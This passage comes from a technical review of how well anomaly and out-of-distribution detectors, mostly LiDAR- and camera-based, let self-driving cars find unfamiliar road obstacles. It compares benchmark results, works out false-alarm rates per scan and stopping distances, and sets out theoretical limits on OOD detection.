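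*Counterfactual Occlusion-Aware Learning via Visibility Intervention for LiDAR Anomaly Detection* (2026) introduces COVAL, a detector that uses the gap an object leaves in the scan by blocking the laser beams. During training, COVAL creates pairs of scans of the same scene with different areas hidden. Its network learns to reconstruct the missing areas and to keep its features stable when visibility changes. NDP's artificial bumps have no such gap behind them. This may explain some of COVAL's lead, but the two detectors also use different networks.

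RGDB, from Jiang, Cao and colleagues' *Reconstruction-Guided Dual-Branch Learning for LiDAR Anomalous Object Detection* (2026), has the highest AP in the table. It combines two ways of scoring each LiDAR point. One branch learns to separate familiar points from artificial anomalies, including boxes, cylinders and other solids placed on the road as well as NDP's bumps. The other branch tries to rebuild each point's features from six patterns learned from normal scenes, then uses a Mahalanobis score to check whether the errors differ from those on familiar points.

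RGDB's lead over COVAL is small, and COVAL matches slightly more objects. RGDB also uses up to four earlier scans, while the other detectors in the comparison use one scan at a time. The comparison covers only the validation scenes, so it can't show whether either detector would keep its lead over NDP on the hidden scenes.

Jiang and colleagues also found that training on artificial anomalies can be unstable. When they trained the first branch alone, its AP was 87.26 partway through training but only 63.89 at the end. When they trained it together with the reconstruction branch, AP rose from 81.24 to 83.31 over the same period, still below the earlier 87.26. A developer without labelled anomalies would have had no direct way to notice that the first branch, trained alone, was getting worse.

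#### The hidden scenes

On the hidden scenes, the 2025 baselines had an AP of at most 5.17. LIDO later reached an AP of 14.99, with an FPR95 of 34.29%, and NDP reached an AP of 61.31. Li and colleagues describe NDP's result as more than ten times the previous best, which is true compared with the 2025 baselines, but it is about four times LIDO's.

The object-level results are less impressive. The table compares NDP with two of the baselines, in percentages. The last column is the share of predicted objects that matched a real one, calculated from the published recall and F1 scores.

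| Detector | AP | FPR95 | Object recall | Object precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest logit | 0.95 | 81.49 | 26.14 | 1.1 |
| Ensemble | 5.17 | 58.05 | 16.75 | 7.6 |
| NDP | 61.31 | 3.30 | 25.58 | 40 |

NDP matched no more objects than the highest-logit baseline, but it raised far fewer false alarms. About two in five of its predicted objects were real, compared with about one in ninety for the baseline.

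NDP may have noticed more than a quarter of the objects despite its recall of 25.58%, because an outline with 45% overlap counts as a miss, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that its outlines can be inaccurate. Still, its recall was about twice as high on the validation scenes (50.50%), while the recall of the two baselines hardly changed between the two sets. This is possibly because the team chose NDP's settings using the validation scenes. The hidden scenes may also contain more of the objects that NDP in particular finds difficult.

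#### A different ranking on other scans

Mosco and colleagues criticise STU for having simple scenes with few anomalies. Besides the test sets described earlier, which have at most one inserted object per scan, they made harder versions. About 60% of the scans in these versions contain anomalies, often several, and the objects can be on pavements and in car parks as well as on the road.

LIDO beat both the ensemble and the highest-logit detector by a wide margin on STU's hidden scenes, but on the harder version of SemanticKITTI it had an AP of 9.42, compared with 12.04 for the ensemble and 13.84 for the highest-logit detector. The ranking also depends on the metric. On the same SemanticKITTI scans, the highest-logit detector had an FPR95 of 99.32%, compared with 39.04% for LIDO, so LIDO would be the better of the two for a vehicle that has to detect most of an object's points.

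### What the percentages mean for one scan

Even an FPR95 of 1.43% produces a lot of false alarms, because a lidar scan contains so many familiar points. Zhang and colleagues counted 193,879,969 points in STU's 1,960 validation scans, of which 87,499, or about one in 2,200, were anomalous. An average scan therefore has about 98,900 familiar points and 45 anomalous ones.

If a detector catches 95% of the A anomalous points and wrongly flags a share f of the F familiar ones, its precision is

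precision = 0.95A / (0.95A + fF).

For ReinSeg, f is 10.61%, so the detector flags about 20.6 million familiar points to catch 83,000 anomalous ones. This is about 10,500 false points per scan, with a precision of 0.4%. Applying the other detectors' FPR95 to the same points gives:

| Detector | FPR95 | False points per scan | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIDO | 34.85% | 34,500 | 0.1% |
| ReinSeg | 10.61% | 10,500 | 0.4% |
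| NDP | 1.43% | 1,400 | 2.9% |
| COVAL | 0.13% | 130 | 25% |
| RGDB | 0.08% | 80 | 35% |

NDP's AUROC on these scenes is 99.53%, so a random familiar point gets a higher anomaly score than a random anomalous one only 0.47% of the time. But with 98,900 familiar points per scan, an average of about 465 of them still rank above each anomalous point.

NDP's precision is 2.9% here, but its AP is 74.24 because precision is much higher at stricter thresholds. Catching the last few anomalous points adds the most false positives. A vehicle may not need to catch them, since detecting half of the points on a box could be enough to show that something is there.

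In the validation scenes, where the team deliberately put objects in front of the car, FPR95 would have to be about 0.04% for half of the flagged points to be real anomalies at 95% recall. RGDB is within a factor of two of this. But if only one scan in 1,000 contained an object, with the usual 45 points, RGDB would flag about 79,000 false points and 43 correct ones over 1,000 scans. Its precision would be about 0.05%, even though its AUROC and FPR95 would be unchanged.

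### From flagged points to braking

Whether a false alarm matters depends on where the points are, whether they form a plausible object and how long they persist, because a car doesn't brake for single points. Eighty false points scattered over trees and buildings might have no effect, but eighty in one patch of the lane could cause an emergency stop.

The location of ReinSeg's false alarms is therefore a concern. At 95% recall, 19.84 million of its 20.55 million false points were on the road surface. This is far fewer than LIDO's 65.52 million, but a planner couldn't dismiss them as off-road.

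#### Grouping points

Clustering can discard isolated false alarms. Li and colleagues use DBSCAN, which groups flagged points only where enough of them lie close together and treats the rest as noise. This works well against scattered errors, but it doesn't remove a raised drain cover that the detector flags as a whole. It can also discard a real object that has few flagged points.

Jiang and colleagues point out that this kind of clustering can also merge an object with nearby background or split a sparse object. Their program instead starts groups from the highest-scoring points and expands them to nearby points with lower scores. A small network, trained on artificial objects, predicts which of these points belong to the object.

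With this method, RGDB produced 1,531 correct object detections and 331 false ones in the 1,960 validation scans. That is about one false object every six scans, which is far more manageable than 80 false points per scan, although the two figures may come from different thresholds. Some of the 331 may also be real objects with poor outlines. But a lidar that makes ten scans a second would still average 1.7 false objects a second.

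#### Following objects over time

Many of those reports could refer to the same false object, which a planner would need to handle only once. Tracking can combine these repeated reports and remove false alarms that don't recur.

Suppose a particular patch of road has a 10% chance of causing a false alarm in each scan, while a real box has an 80% chance of being detected. If the program accepts only objects it detects in at least three of five scans, it will accept the false alarm 0.9% of the time and the box 94% of the time. The five scans take about half a second, during which a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers 7 metres.

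This calculation assumes that errors in different scans are independent, but as with the standing carpet, they often aren't. A drain cover that looks unusual in one scan will probably look unusual in the next.

Jiang and colleagues measured how much earlier scans help their reconstruction branch. The program uses the car's recorded movement to align up to four previous scans with the current one, then averages the scores of matching points. This raised AP from 76.10 to 83.59 and lowered FPR95 from 1.94% to 0.85%. On the validation scenes, that would reduce false positives per scan from about 1,900 to 840.

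Neither grouping nor tracking can recover an object that the detector doesn't flag at all. To see how often this happened, Jiang and colleagues set both branches to flag 0.1% of familiar points. The branch trained on artificial anomalies missed 678 objects completely, counting each object once per scan. The reconstruction branch flagged at least one point on 249 of these, so both branches missed the other 429. This count includes very small objects, some of which may have returned only a point or two.

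STU's metrics don't include needless stops per hour or kilometre. Measuring these would require long recordings of ordinary driving, in which most scans contain no unfamiliar object, and a planner that decides which detections require braking. The closest evidence is a test by Jiang and colleagues on 287 scans without anomalies. At the same 0.1% setting, the reconstruction branch flagged an average of 77 points per scan and the other branch 101. It is unknown how many of these points would have formed an obstacle in the car's path.

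### Distance and size

An average over a whole benchmark can hide poor performance on distant objects. Nekrasov and colleagues calculated AP separately for five distance bands. For the ensemble, the best of their baselines, it was:

| Distance | AP |
|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 7.63 |
| 10–20 m | 8.49 |
| 20–30 m | 3.42 |
| 30–40 m | 0.38 |
| 40–50 m | 0.03 |

The last figure is about what a random ranking would achieve if anomalies were as rare in that band as in the validation scenes overall. Part of the decline may be because anomalies are rarer at longer distances, which lowers AP. Distant objects are also harder to recognise. At 45 metres, the sensor's rows are about 27 centimetres apart, so a low box returns one row of points or none.

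Objects with more points were easier to detect. Nekrasov and colleagues divided the recordings into three groups by the maximum number of points on an object per metre of its height. The ensemble's AP was 2.50 for the group with the fewest points, 4.30 for the middle group and 14.35 for the group with the most. This measure depends on both size and distance, because a small object close to the car can return as many points as a large one further away.

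These results are for a 2025 detector, and newer ones may perform much better at long range. Zhang and colleagues report that adding camera images improved AP in every distance band, including by 6.0 points within 10 metres and 6.3 points between 10 and 20 metres. However, the improvement varied across recordings. Pooling all points gave a gain of 5.65, but the average per recording was only 3.07, and three of the 19 recordings did not improve.

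A detector must work farther ahead at higher speeds. With one second to react and firm braking at 6 metres per second squared, a car needs about 30 metres to stop from 50 kilometres an hour and about 92 metres from 100. Nekrasov and colleagues labelled anomalies up to 150 metres away but score detectors only within 50 metres, because the labels in SemanticKITTI, their main training set, end there. Even a perfect STU score would therefore be little evidence that a car could stop for a mattress on a motorway.

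## Can a machine avoid an object it cannot recognise?

A car can avoid a sofa without knowing that it is a sofa, as long as it detects something solid in its path. Class-agnostic detection is the task of locating objects without identifying what they are.

Ordinary detectors are poor at finding objects they cannot recognise, because they learn to find the known classes and often produce no box for anything else. Soum-Fontez, Deschaud and Goulette (2024), in *HD-OOD3D*, tested the lidar detector CenterPoint on Argoverse 2, a large set of driving recordings. They treated 15 common classes as known and 11 rare ones, including strollers, wheelchairs and dogs, as unknown. CenterPoint's boxes matched 50.2% of the known objects but only 24.1% of the unknown ones. On nuScenes, whose scans are sparser, the figures were 45.0% and 12.9%. These percentages depend on how closely a box has to match and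 how confident the detector has to be, so the remainders aren't plain miss rates. Still, an out-of-distribution score computed on the detector's boxes would not have been applied to about three-quarters of the unknown objects in Argoverse 2.

### Testing for anything that rises from the road

The oldest alternative uses geometry alone. Two cameras mounted side by side record the same object at slightly different horizontal positions. The difference in pixels, or disparity, is

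d = fB / Z,

where f is the focal length in pixels, B is the distance between the cameras and Z is the distance to the object.

On a flat road, disparity falls steadily from the bottom of the image towards the horizon, because higher rows show more distant road. On an upright surface, disparity stays the same from row to row. A program can test which pattern better fits each small patch of the image without needing examples of obstacles. Shoeb and colleagues mention a three-camera version of this test from 1998 and a later version that treats the choice as a statistical hypothesis test.

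The difference between the two patterns can be small. Suppose f is 1,000 pixels, the cameras are 30 centimetres apart and 1.2 metres above the road, and a plank 12 centimetres high lies ahead. The disparity at the plank's top edge differs from that of bare road in the same image row by 1.5 pixels at 20 metres and 0.6 pixels at 50 metres. Stereo also requires exact calibration, and Shoeb and colleagues point out that vibration can move the cameras independently. If one camera turns sideways by 0.06 degrees, every disparity shifts by about a pixel, and an object 50 metres away appears to be at 43 or 60 metres, depending on which way the camera turned.

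Lidar avoids this problem because it measures distance directly. But a height test on lidar points has the same difficulty as ground removal, because a threshold low enough to keep the plank also keeps bumps in the road. Both kinds of height test also detect only hazards that stand above the surface. Detecting a pothole requires a separate test for points below the road, and neither test detects a patch of ice, because it is level with the road.

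### Learning what objects have in common

A neural network could instead learn what objects look like in general. Schmarje, Sakmann and colleagues (2024), in *UNCOVER*, tried this with a fast camera detector. For each predicted box P, the network learns to estimate how much of the box is covered by labelled objects of any class:

t = |P ∩ (G₁ ∪ … ∪ Gₙ)| / |P|,

where G₁ to Gₙ are the labelled boxes in the image.

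The usual measure of a box's quality is its overlap with the single best-matching object, which penalises poor outlines. Suppose a predicted box of 5,000 pixels contains two cars of 2,000 pixels each. The best overlap is 2,000/5,000, or 0.4, but t, the share of the box covered by objects, is 4,000/5,000, or 0.8. A box can therefore have a high t even if it outlines neither car correctly. This makes t useful for unfamiliar objects, which the network has not been trained to outline. The program keeps a box if its estimated t is high enough, even if no class has much support, and labels it "unknown".

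On Fishyscapes Lost and Found, the new score raised recall of unfamiliar objects from 52.5% to 58.6%, measured over the 100 highest-ranked unknown boxes in each image. But the network also trained on an "unknown" class made up of everyday objects from LVIS, a collection of photographs with many kinds of object labelled. Without that class, recall fell to 48.1%, so much of what the network learned about objects in general came from seeing many labelled kinds. The network found only 15.7% of the bins, bags and other movable items in Cityscapes, which are often small and partly hidden.

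The detector also reported shadows and road markings as objects, which could trigger an emergency brake. Schmarje and colleagues removed many of these with a geometric check. The program uses a depth map from stereo cameras to measure how much the depth changes from row to row inside each box. If at least 30% of the pixels show almost no change, the box probably contains something upright and the program keeps it. On Fishyscapes, this cut the false-positive rate by a quarter with no loss of recall. The check works only at short range. The program can't measure the change in depth further away, so it keeps every distant box. The check would probably also remove a sheet of plywood lying flat on the road.

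### Occupancy grids

An occupancy grid divides the space around the vehicle into cells and stores the probability that each one is occupied. A single lidar measurement provides evidence about many cells, because the cell where the beam reflects is probably occupied and the cells it crossed on the way are probably empty.

The program updates the odds that a cell is occupied by multiplying them by the strength of the new evidence. If each reflection favours "occupied" by four to one and the cell starts at even odds, three reflections raise the odds to 64 to one, or about 98%. A cell behind a parked van, which no beam has reached, stays at 50%. The method needs no list of object classes, and it lets a planner distinguish empty space from space the sensor hasn't measured.

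A grid still has the sensor's blind spots, and a careless design can make them worse. In the earlier example, a 32-beam lidar detects a low object, but its beams then pass over the object for the next 30 metres of the approach. A two-dimensional grid that treats every crossing as evidence of free space would gradually erase the object. A three-dimensional grid avoids this by marking as free only the small cubes that a beam crossed, which leaves the space beneath the beam unknown.

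### Learned occupancy prediction

Newer systems, many of which use only cameras, use a neural network to predict the contents of every voxel in a three-dimensional grid, including voxels hidden behind other objects. They usually treat "empty" as one more class alongside "road" and "car", so deciding whether space is free becomes part of closed-set classification. The network can therefore label an unfamiliar object as a familiar one or as empty space.

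In *Out-of-Distribution Semantic Occupancy Prediction*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) were the first to combine this kind of prediction with OOD detection. To make test scenes, they used an image generator to add 26 kinds of objects to photographs from two driving datasets, then estimated each object's distance and converted the object to voxels. They also converted two real recordings from STU.

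The OccOoD detector scores voxels in two ways. For compact classes such as cars and people, it measures how far the direction of a voxel's logits differs from the class average. For large areas such as road and vegetation, it uses entropy. In one street scene, the network labelled a box on the road "motorcycle", but the out-of-distribution score flagged it. Even without the flag, the wrong label would have marked the space as occupied for a planner.

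An object that the network predicts as empty space is more dangerous. OccOoD gives every "empty" voxel the lowest anomaly score in the scene. This removes many false alarms, and on one synthetic test it raised average precision from 14.86 to 31.83. But if the network overlooks an object completely, the object's position also gets the lowest score.

In an example from *ProOOD*, by Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2026), an earlier network reduced a piece of clothing on the road to a few scattered voxels and gave it a low anomaly score. The new method recovered the clothing and gave it a much higher score. It stores a typical feature vector for each known class and adds a weighted mixture of these vectors to hidden regions, which helps it fill in missing shapes. Adding this mixture could also make the hidden part of an unfamiliar object look more like a known class, although the overall results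 improved.

The table shows each method's average precision as its own developers reported it, counting a detection as correct if it is within 1.2 metres of the object:

| Test | OccOoD (2025) | ProOOD (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic objects, VAA-KITTI | 31.83 | 62.65 |
| Synthetic objects, VAA-KITTI-360 | 46.28 | 57.50 |
| Real objects, VAA-STU | 11.39 | 24.21 |

Precision on real objects doubled in a year but remained far below precision on synthetic ones. The 1.2-metre tolerance is also generous, at about a third of the width of a typical lane. At 0.8 metres, ProOOD's score on real objects falls to 7.98. On VAA-KITTI-360, both methods had an AUROC slightly below 50%, so they ranked anomalous voxels no better than chance overall, despite the high precision in the table.

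Both methods infer distance from camera images, so these results don't count against occupancy grids in general. A lidar grid measures distance instead. A network can fill gaps in a measured grid, but letting its prediction of "empty" override a laser reflection would be risky.

### Grouping points by motion

Points that move together probably belong to the same object. A program can estimate how each point moved between scans, subtract the vehicle's own movement and group nearby points with similar velocities. This would separate a loose tyre rolling across the lane from the parked car beside it, even if the program had no "tyre" class.

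Detecting objects by their motion does not work for debris lying still, because once the program has subtracted the vehicle's movement, a mattress on the road has the same velocity as the road. Slow objects are also difficult to detect. If positions are uncertain by 5 centimetres and scans are a tenth of a second apart, the estimated speed can be wrong by half a metre per second. Measuring over a longer period reduces this error but delays detection.

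### Adding cameras to a lidar

A second sensor can help where the first provides little evidence. A distant bucket may return one row of lidar points or none, while in a camera image it may be ten pixels tall and a different colour from the road.

ReinSeg, by Haifa Zhang and colleagues, adds cameras to the lidar detector LIDO, and a set of controlled comparisons shows how much they contribute. The method has four steps:

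1. A lidar network computes features for every point. After adapting it to the STU vehicle's scans, the team froze both this network and LIDO's scoring formula.
2. The program divides the ground plan into cells 25 centimetres wide and converts the images from eight cameras into 896 small pieces, each with its own features.
3. For every cell that contains lidar points, an attention mechanism selects the most relevant image pieces, wherever they are. The program doesn't use the known geometry between cameras and lidar to find them.
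4. A small network turns the selected image features into a correction, which the program adds to the features of each lidar point in the cell.

The team limited the correction to 10% of the length of the point's original feature vector, which can turn the vector by at most 5.7 degrees. After training, the correction was 5.6% of the vector's length, or about 3 degrees.

The table shows results on STU's validation scenes:

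| Version | AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen lidar network | 30.02 | 12.87 |
| Extra trained layers, no images | 32.99 | 11.58 |
| Learned constants instead of images | 33.48 | 10.71 |
| Full method | 35.67 | 10.61 |
| Full method without the 10% limit | 18.43 | 77.77 |

The full method raised AP by 5.65 points, but the extra layers raised it by 2.97 points without any images. The images therefore added only 2.68 points, or 2.19 compared with learned constants. Zhang and colleagues attribute the whole gain to the images, but these figures don't support that claim.

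Another of their tests suggests that the images' content mattered even less. When they gave the trained model images from a different part of the same drive, at least 25 metres away, AP fell only from 35.67 to 34.96, even though those images couldn't show the bucket ahead. The model may have learned mostly what kind of street it was on, which could still help it recognise ordinary surfaces and raise fewer false alarms.

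Removing the limit reduced AP to 18.43, well below the lidar network alone, probably because the image layers learned only from familiar objects. Their training rewards corrections that make points fit known classes, and a large enough correction could also make points on an unfamiliar object fit one. LIDO's score depends on the direction and length of the feature vectors, so such a correction would remove the evidence the score is based on. Training the lidar network and scoring formula along with the image layers led to a similar trade-off. Overlap with the correct labels for known classes rose from 53% to 79%, but FPR95 rose from 10.61% to 51.81%.

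The exact limit may not suit other scenes. AP was 31.92 with a limit of 5% and 34.54 with 20%, but the team compared these settings on the same validation scenes. ReinSeg also scores only points that the lidar measured. If no beam hits the bucket, the cameras can't add it, even if it appears clearly in the images.

### What broad pretraining adds

Another approach starts with a model trained on so many images that few objects are completely new to it. The obstacle detector of Shoeb and colleagues, described earlier, uses the Segment Anything Model (SAM), which learned from 11 million images. The detector places a regular grid of points over a street photograph, and SAM returns a mask for whatever lies at each point.

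On the LostAndFound photographs, this method had an object-level precision of 95.9% and an F1 score of 72.6, about 11 points higher than the best earlier method's F1 score. But it missed more than 5% of the obstacles because SAM did not outline them separately. Small objects can fall between the grid points, and the method treats anything without its own mask as free road. An occupancy grid has a safer default because it leaves space marked as unknown until there is evidence about it.

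Two road methods from July 2026 also use large pretrained models. The first, *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (Yan and Elger, 2026), begins with a free-space test. A standard network marks the road, and the program draws a filled outline around it. Any gap inside the outline is a possible obstacle. The program then checks each gap with CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images to give matching pictures and texts similar features. If CLIP assigns a gap to one of 19 familiar classes, such as car or person, with more than 80% confidence, the program discards it.

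On the validation images of Fishyscapes Lost and Found, this raised AP to 67.41, from 17.20 for the method it builds on. Adding general phrases such as "an unexpected object on the road" raised it to 75.01. The method needs no further training, but it depends heavily on the original road mask. If the network labels a plank as road, the mask has no gap to check. An object at the edge of the road may not leave an enclosed gap either.

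In *LARAD*, Mu, Chen and Xu (2026) trained DINOv2, the self-supervised model described earlier, to recognise objects in the wrong place. They moved ordinary roadside items onto the road in more than 6,000 street photographs. The items had the same lighting and texture as the rest of the scene, so the network had to learn from their position. A traffic cone in the lane is not out of distribution in the sense used here, but a car still has to avoid it.

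LARAD reached an AP of 96.59 on the anomaly track of SegmentMeIfYouCan and 77.81 on Fishyscapes Lost and Found, where another method, PixOOD, reached 93.55. Mu and colleagues attribute this gap to their use of context, which makes the network less sensitive to very small, isolated objects. The rearranged photographs helped only modestly, raising AP on another benchmark, RoadAnomaly, from 92.08 to 94.13. LARAD also wrongly flagged a carriage and distant mountains as anomalies, because nothing like them had appeared in its training scenes.

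More data makes such gaps rarer but doesn't eliminate them. If a kind of object appears in a fraction p of images, the chance that none of n random images contains it is about e^(−np). For a kind in one image in 10 million, the chance is 33% with SAM's 11 million images and practically zero with CLIP's 400 million. For a kind in one image in a billion, it is still 67% with CLIP's 400 million. There may be many such kinds, and a vehicle fleet that drives long enough will encounter some of them.

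An object can be hard to recognise even if it appeared in the training data. Most photographs of mattresses probably show them in bedrooms, so a model may recognise mattresses well there and still miss one that is ten pixels tall on a wet road at night. The obstacles SAM missed included small objects of ordinary kinds.

### Why a prompt list is still a list

An open-vocabulary detector searches an image for objects that match written phrases, so users can add a new class without retraining it. Schmarje and colleagues tested two such detectors on driving scenes. With ChatGPT's help, they listed about 50 things besides the known classes that might appear on a road.

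The list includes shopping carts, sandbags and helicopters, but not mattresses, sofas or kayaks, all of which appear in the crash reports described earlier. It also contains general phrases such as "road obstacle" and "spilled cargo", which might cover them. On Fishyscapes, a detector called Grounding DINO found 74.0% of the unfamiliar objects with this list, compared with 58.6% for Schmarje and colleagues' own detector, but it processed only six images a second. YOLO-World processed 31 images a second but found only 33.7% of the objects. Newer hardware would reduce the difference in speed, but the list would still be incomplete.

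Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues tested a range of these models in *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* (2024) and found that when an object is not on the list, the models often give it one of the listed names. The cause is the same as in an ordinary closed-set classifier. CLIP, for example, measures the similarity between an image and each phrase, multiplies the similarities by about 100 and applies softmax. If a mattress has a similarity of 0.21 to "truck" and 0.16 to each of 18 other phrases, "truck" gets a probability of 89%, even though none of the phrases is a good match. Yan and Elger's 80% rule would classify the mattress as familiar and discard it.

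Adding the phrase "an unexpected object on the road" could fix this example. If the phrase's similarity to the mattress is 0.22, the probability of "truck" falls to 26% and the program keeps the alarm. But this works only if the general phrase matches the mattress about as well as "truck" does, and the model may have been trained on few captions that show what "unexpected" looks like.

Making the list much longer doesn't solve the problem either. Miller and colleagues found that as they added more classes, the models got worse both at their original task and at handling objects still missing from the list. Each new phrase is another name the model can wrongly give to any object, familiar or not.

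### Plastic bags, steam and tall grass

The main objection to avoiding everything is that many harmless things occupy space. A drifting plastic bag, steam from a drain and tall grass leaning over the kerb can all reflect laser light. A car that braked hard for each of them would be unpleasant to ride in and could be hit from behind. The car therefore seems to need some recognition to decide which objects to avoid.

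A car can often tell whether it needs to avoid an object from the object's size, position and motion, without recognising it. Grass beside the lane isn't in the car's path, and a sign above the road is too high to hit. Steam changes shape from scan to scan, and some lidar beams pass through it and reflect off the road behind. An empty bag lifts and turns in the wind in a way that a box doesn't. But a stationary object a metre high in the middle of the lane is a good reason to brake, whatever it is.

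Time also helps. In the earlier example, a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour had to brake firmly to stop within 30 metres. If it detects the object at 60 metres, it can brake about a third as hard, which is ordinary braking. Let q be the probability that an object is solid enough to cause harm. If braking would prevent the collision, it is worthwhile when

q > (cost of braking) / (cost of a collision).

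If a collision is 1,000 times as bad as slowing gently and 20 times as bad as an emergency stop, the car should slow gently for anything with more than a 0.1% chance of being solid, but make an emergency stop only if that chance exceeds 5%. Detecting an object early, even without recognising it, lets the car begin slowing while its sensors collect more evidence.

Geometry alone can't always show whether an object needs to be avoided. An empty bag lying still and a bag full of rubble can have the same size, height and motion, so no rule based on these measurements can separate them. Recognising an object also helps to predict what will happen next. A dog at the kerb may run into the road, while a box of the same size won't. A rolling ball is harmless, but a child may be running after it. Existing benchmarks don't test these judgements. STU's unfamiliar objects include swimming noodles and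 ladders, but its scoring doesn't account for how much damage hitting each one would do.

A car can rely less on recognition if it treats anything solid-looking in its path as dangerous unless it recognises the object as harmless. A closed-set classifier could still mislabel a crumpled sheet of metal as a plastic bag. But a list of harmless things is easier to compile than a list of hazards. Grass, steam and bags probably cause most of the unnecessary braking because they are common, which also makes it possible for developers to collect thousands of examples of each. A cattle trough wouldn't need to be on any list, because the car would brake for it by default.

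## What would count as a remedy, and how could it be shown?

An ideal remedy would flag every unfamiliar object and no familiar one, whatever appeared on the road. Researchers have proved that nobody can guarantee this, even with unlimited training data. Their proofs also indicate what a weaker guarantee would have to include.

### Every score has a blind spot

Suppose familiar inputs come from a distribution P and unfamiliar ones from another distribution Q. *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proves that for every score a detector might use, some Q produces the same distribution of scores as P. Against such a Q, a detector that wrongly flags 5% of familiar inputs also catches only 5% of unfamiliar ones, which is no better than flagging inputs at random. This is true even if the detector has an exact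 model of P, as long as different inputs can have the same score.

We can construct such a Q by making some of the inputs that share a score more common and others rarer, while keeping the total probability of each score unchanged. Q then differs from the original distribution but produces the same distribution of scores, so any threshold flags the same share of inputs from both.

For example, a detector could score each object by its distance from the average height and width of the made-up pedestrians from earlier. As before, a threshold of about 3 standard deviations flags 1% of pedestrians. Now suppose a new kind of object is always wider than the average pedestrian when it is taller, and narrower when it is shorter. We can generate its measurements from those of pedestrians by reflecting the width around its average of 0.6 metres whenever height and width deviate in opposite directions.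 This doesn't change the distance from the average, so the detector flags 1% of these objects too.

Multiplying the two deviations would give a better score, because the product is positive for every object of the new kind but for only half of the pedestrians. Suppose, however, that we generate another kind of object by reversing both deviations of every pedestrian who is shorter than average. These objects are all taller than the average pedestrian, but reversing both signs leaves the product unchanged, so this second score can't distinguish them from pedestrians.

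The standing carpet was undetectable because height and width didn't contain the necessary information. In this example, height and width do contain that information, but reducing them to one score discards part of it.

These objects are artificial, and their measurements overlap with those of pedestrians, while a sofa's would not. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath think real collections of new images probably don't overlap with the training data, and they attribute detectors' failures on such images to inaccurate models. They prove that no detector can be guaranteed to work on every possible outlier, but a detector could still be very good at finding sofas.

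They also show why good results on familiar data are weak evidence. Suppose there are a million equally common familiar images and 10,000 unfamiliar ones that never occur in training. If a model wrongly splits 1% of the total probability evenly among the unfamiliar images and the rest evenly among the familiar ones, each unfamiliar image is slightly more probable than each familiar one, so a detector that flags improbable images would fail completely. But the model's average log-probability on familiar images would fall only from about −13.82 to −13.83, which a developer would hardly notice.

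### When detection can be learned

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) examines when a detector trained only on familiar examples can approach the best possible error rate as the number of examples grows. The detector must do this for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar distributions in a given set, because the training data doesn't show which unfamiliar objects it will face.

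Let α be the share of unfamiliar objects, and let R_in and R_out be the error rates on familiar and unfamiliar objects. Fang and colleagues proved that learning requires

min [(1 − α) R_in + α R_out] = (1 − α) min R_in + α min R_out

for every α, where each minimum is over all the rules the detector could learn. In other words, a single rule must do as well on both groups as the best separate rule does on each.

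This fails if standing carpets have exactly the same measurements as pedestrians. Accepting everything makes no errors on pedestrians, and flagging everything makes no errors on carpets, so the right side is zero, but no single rule does both. If 10% of the objects are carpets, the best rule is to accept everything, which gives an error rate of 10%. If 90% are carpets, the best rule is to flag everything. A detector trained only on pedestrians has no information about which case applies.

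Even if the two groups never overlap, a detector may be unable to learn the boundary between them. Suppose height is the only feature, and the tallest pedestrian in the training data is 1.95 metres tall. The training data is consistent with a 1.97-metre object being either a slightly taller pedestrian or a new kind of object. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) proved in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that, without further assumptions, this problem remains no matter how flexible the detector is.

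They also proved that detection becomes learnable if every unfamiliar object is more than a known distance τ from every possible familiar one. The detector can then accept anything within τ of a training example, such as within 10 centimetres of a training pedestrian's height, and flag the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar object, and its false alarms become rarer as the training examples fill the range of pedestrian heights. They obtained similar results without a fixed gap, as long as the groups don't overlap and one of the distributions changes smoothly, no faster than a known rate.

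The detector could still need an impractical amount of data. If pedestrians vary by 70 centimetres in height, seven intervals of 10 centimetres cover the range, and the detector needs at least one example in each. With the Touareg's 28 features, seven intervals per feature would give more than 10²³ combinations. Real pedestrians would occupy a tiny fraction of these, but it isn't clear how large that fraction is. The value of τ for road debris is also unknown.

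The most practical condition, which Fang and colleagues call compatibility, is that a single rule must be close to the best possible for the familiar objects and also for every set of unfamiliar objects that might accompany them. If the familiar objects are standing pedestrians and the unfamiliar ones are mattresses and ladders lying flat, the rule "flag anything under half a metre high" works for all of them. If carpets standing upright might also appear, no such rule exists, because any rule that flags the carpets would also flag pedestrians.

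Whether detection is possible therefore depends on which unfamiliar objects we include, so a remedy has to name the objects, sizes and distances it covers. For example, a developer might promise to detect any solid object at least 30 centimetres high and 30 centimetres wide on the road surface, up to 60 metres ahead, in daylight and without snow. Someone could test this promise and find it false, unlike a promise to "handle the unexpected".

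### Six tests for a remedy

The failures described in earlier sections suggest six tests:

1. It covers a stated range of hazards. The range should include material and position as well as size and distance, since a black tyre and a white box of the same size reflect different amounts of laser light.
2. It closes the loss at every stage. If sensing, segmentation, feature extraction and the final decision each preserve 95% of the objects that reach them, only 81% survive all four. Making the final decision perfect would raise this to just 86%.
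3. It holds on a sensor it was not tuned for. Otherwise, the developer must repeat the tests whenever a supplier changes the lidar or an engineer moves it.
4. It reports recall per object at a tolerable number of alarms per hour. Both figures must come from the same threshold, because a detector can achieve either one alone by flagging everything or nothing.
5. It works on objects that its builders did not choose. Builders tend to think of the same objects when they design a detector and when they test it.
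6. It changes what the machine does. An alarm that the planner ignores doesn't prevent a collision.

The table applies these tests to six candidate remedies. "Not shown" means that the experiments described earlier didn't measure it.

| Candidate | Stated range | Every stage | New sensor | Alarms per hour | Independent objects | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold tuning | Partly | No | No | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
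| More training classes | Yes | No | No | Not shown | No | Partly |
| OOD scores | No | No | Partly | Not shown | Partly | Not shown |
| Synthetic outliers | Partly | No | Not shown | Not shown | Partly | Not shown |
| Class-agnostic detection | Partly | Partly | Not shown | Not shown | Partly | Partly |
| Foundation models | No | No | Not shown | Not shown | Partly | Not shown |

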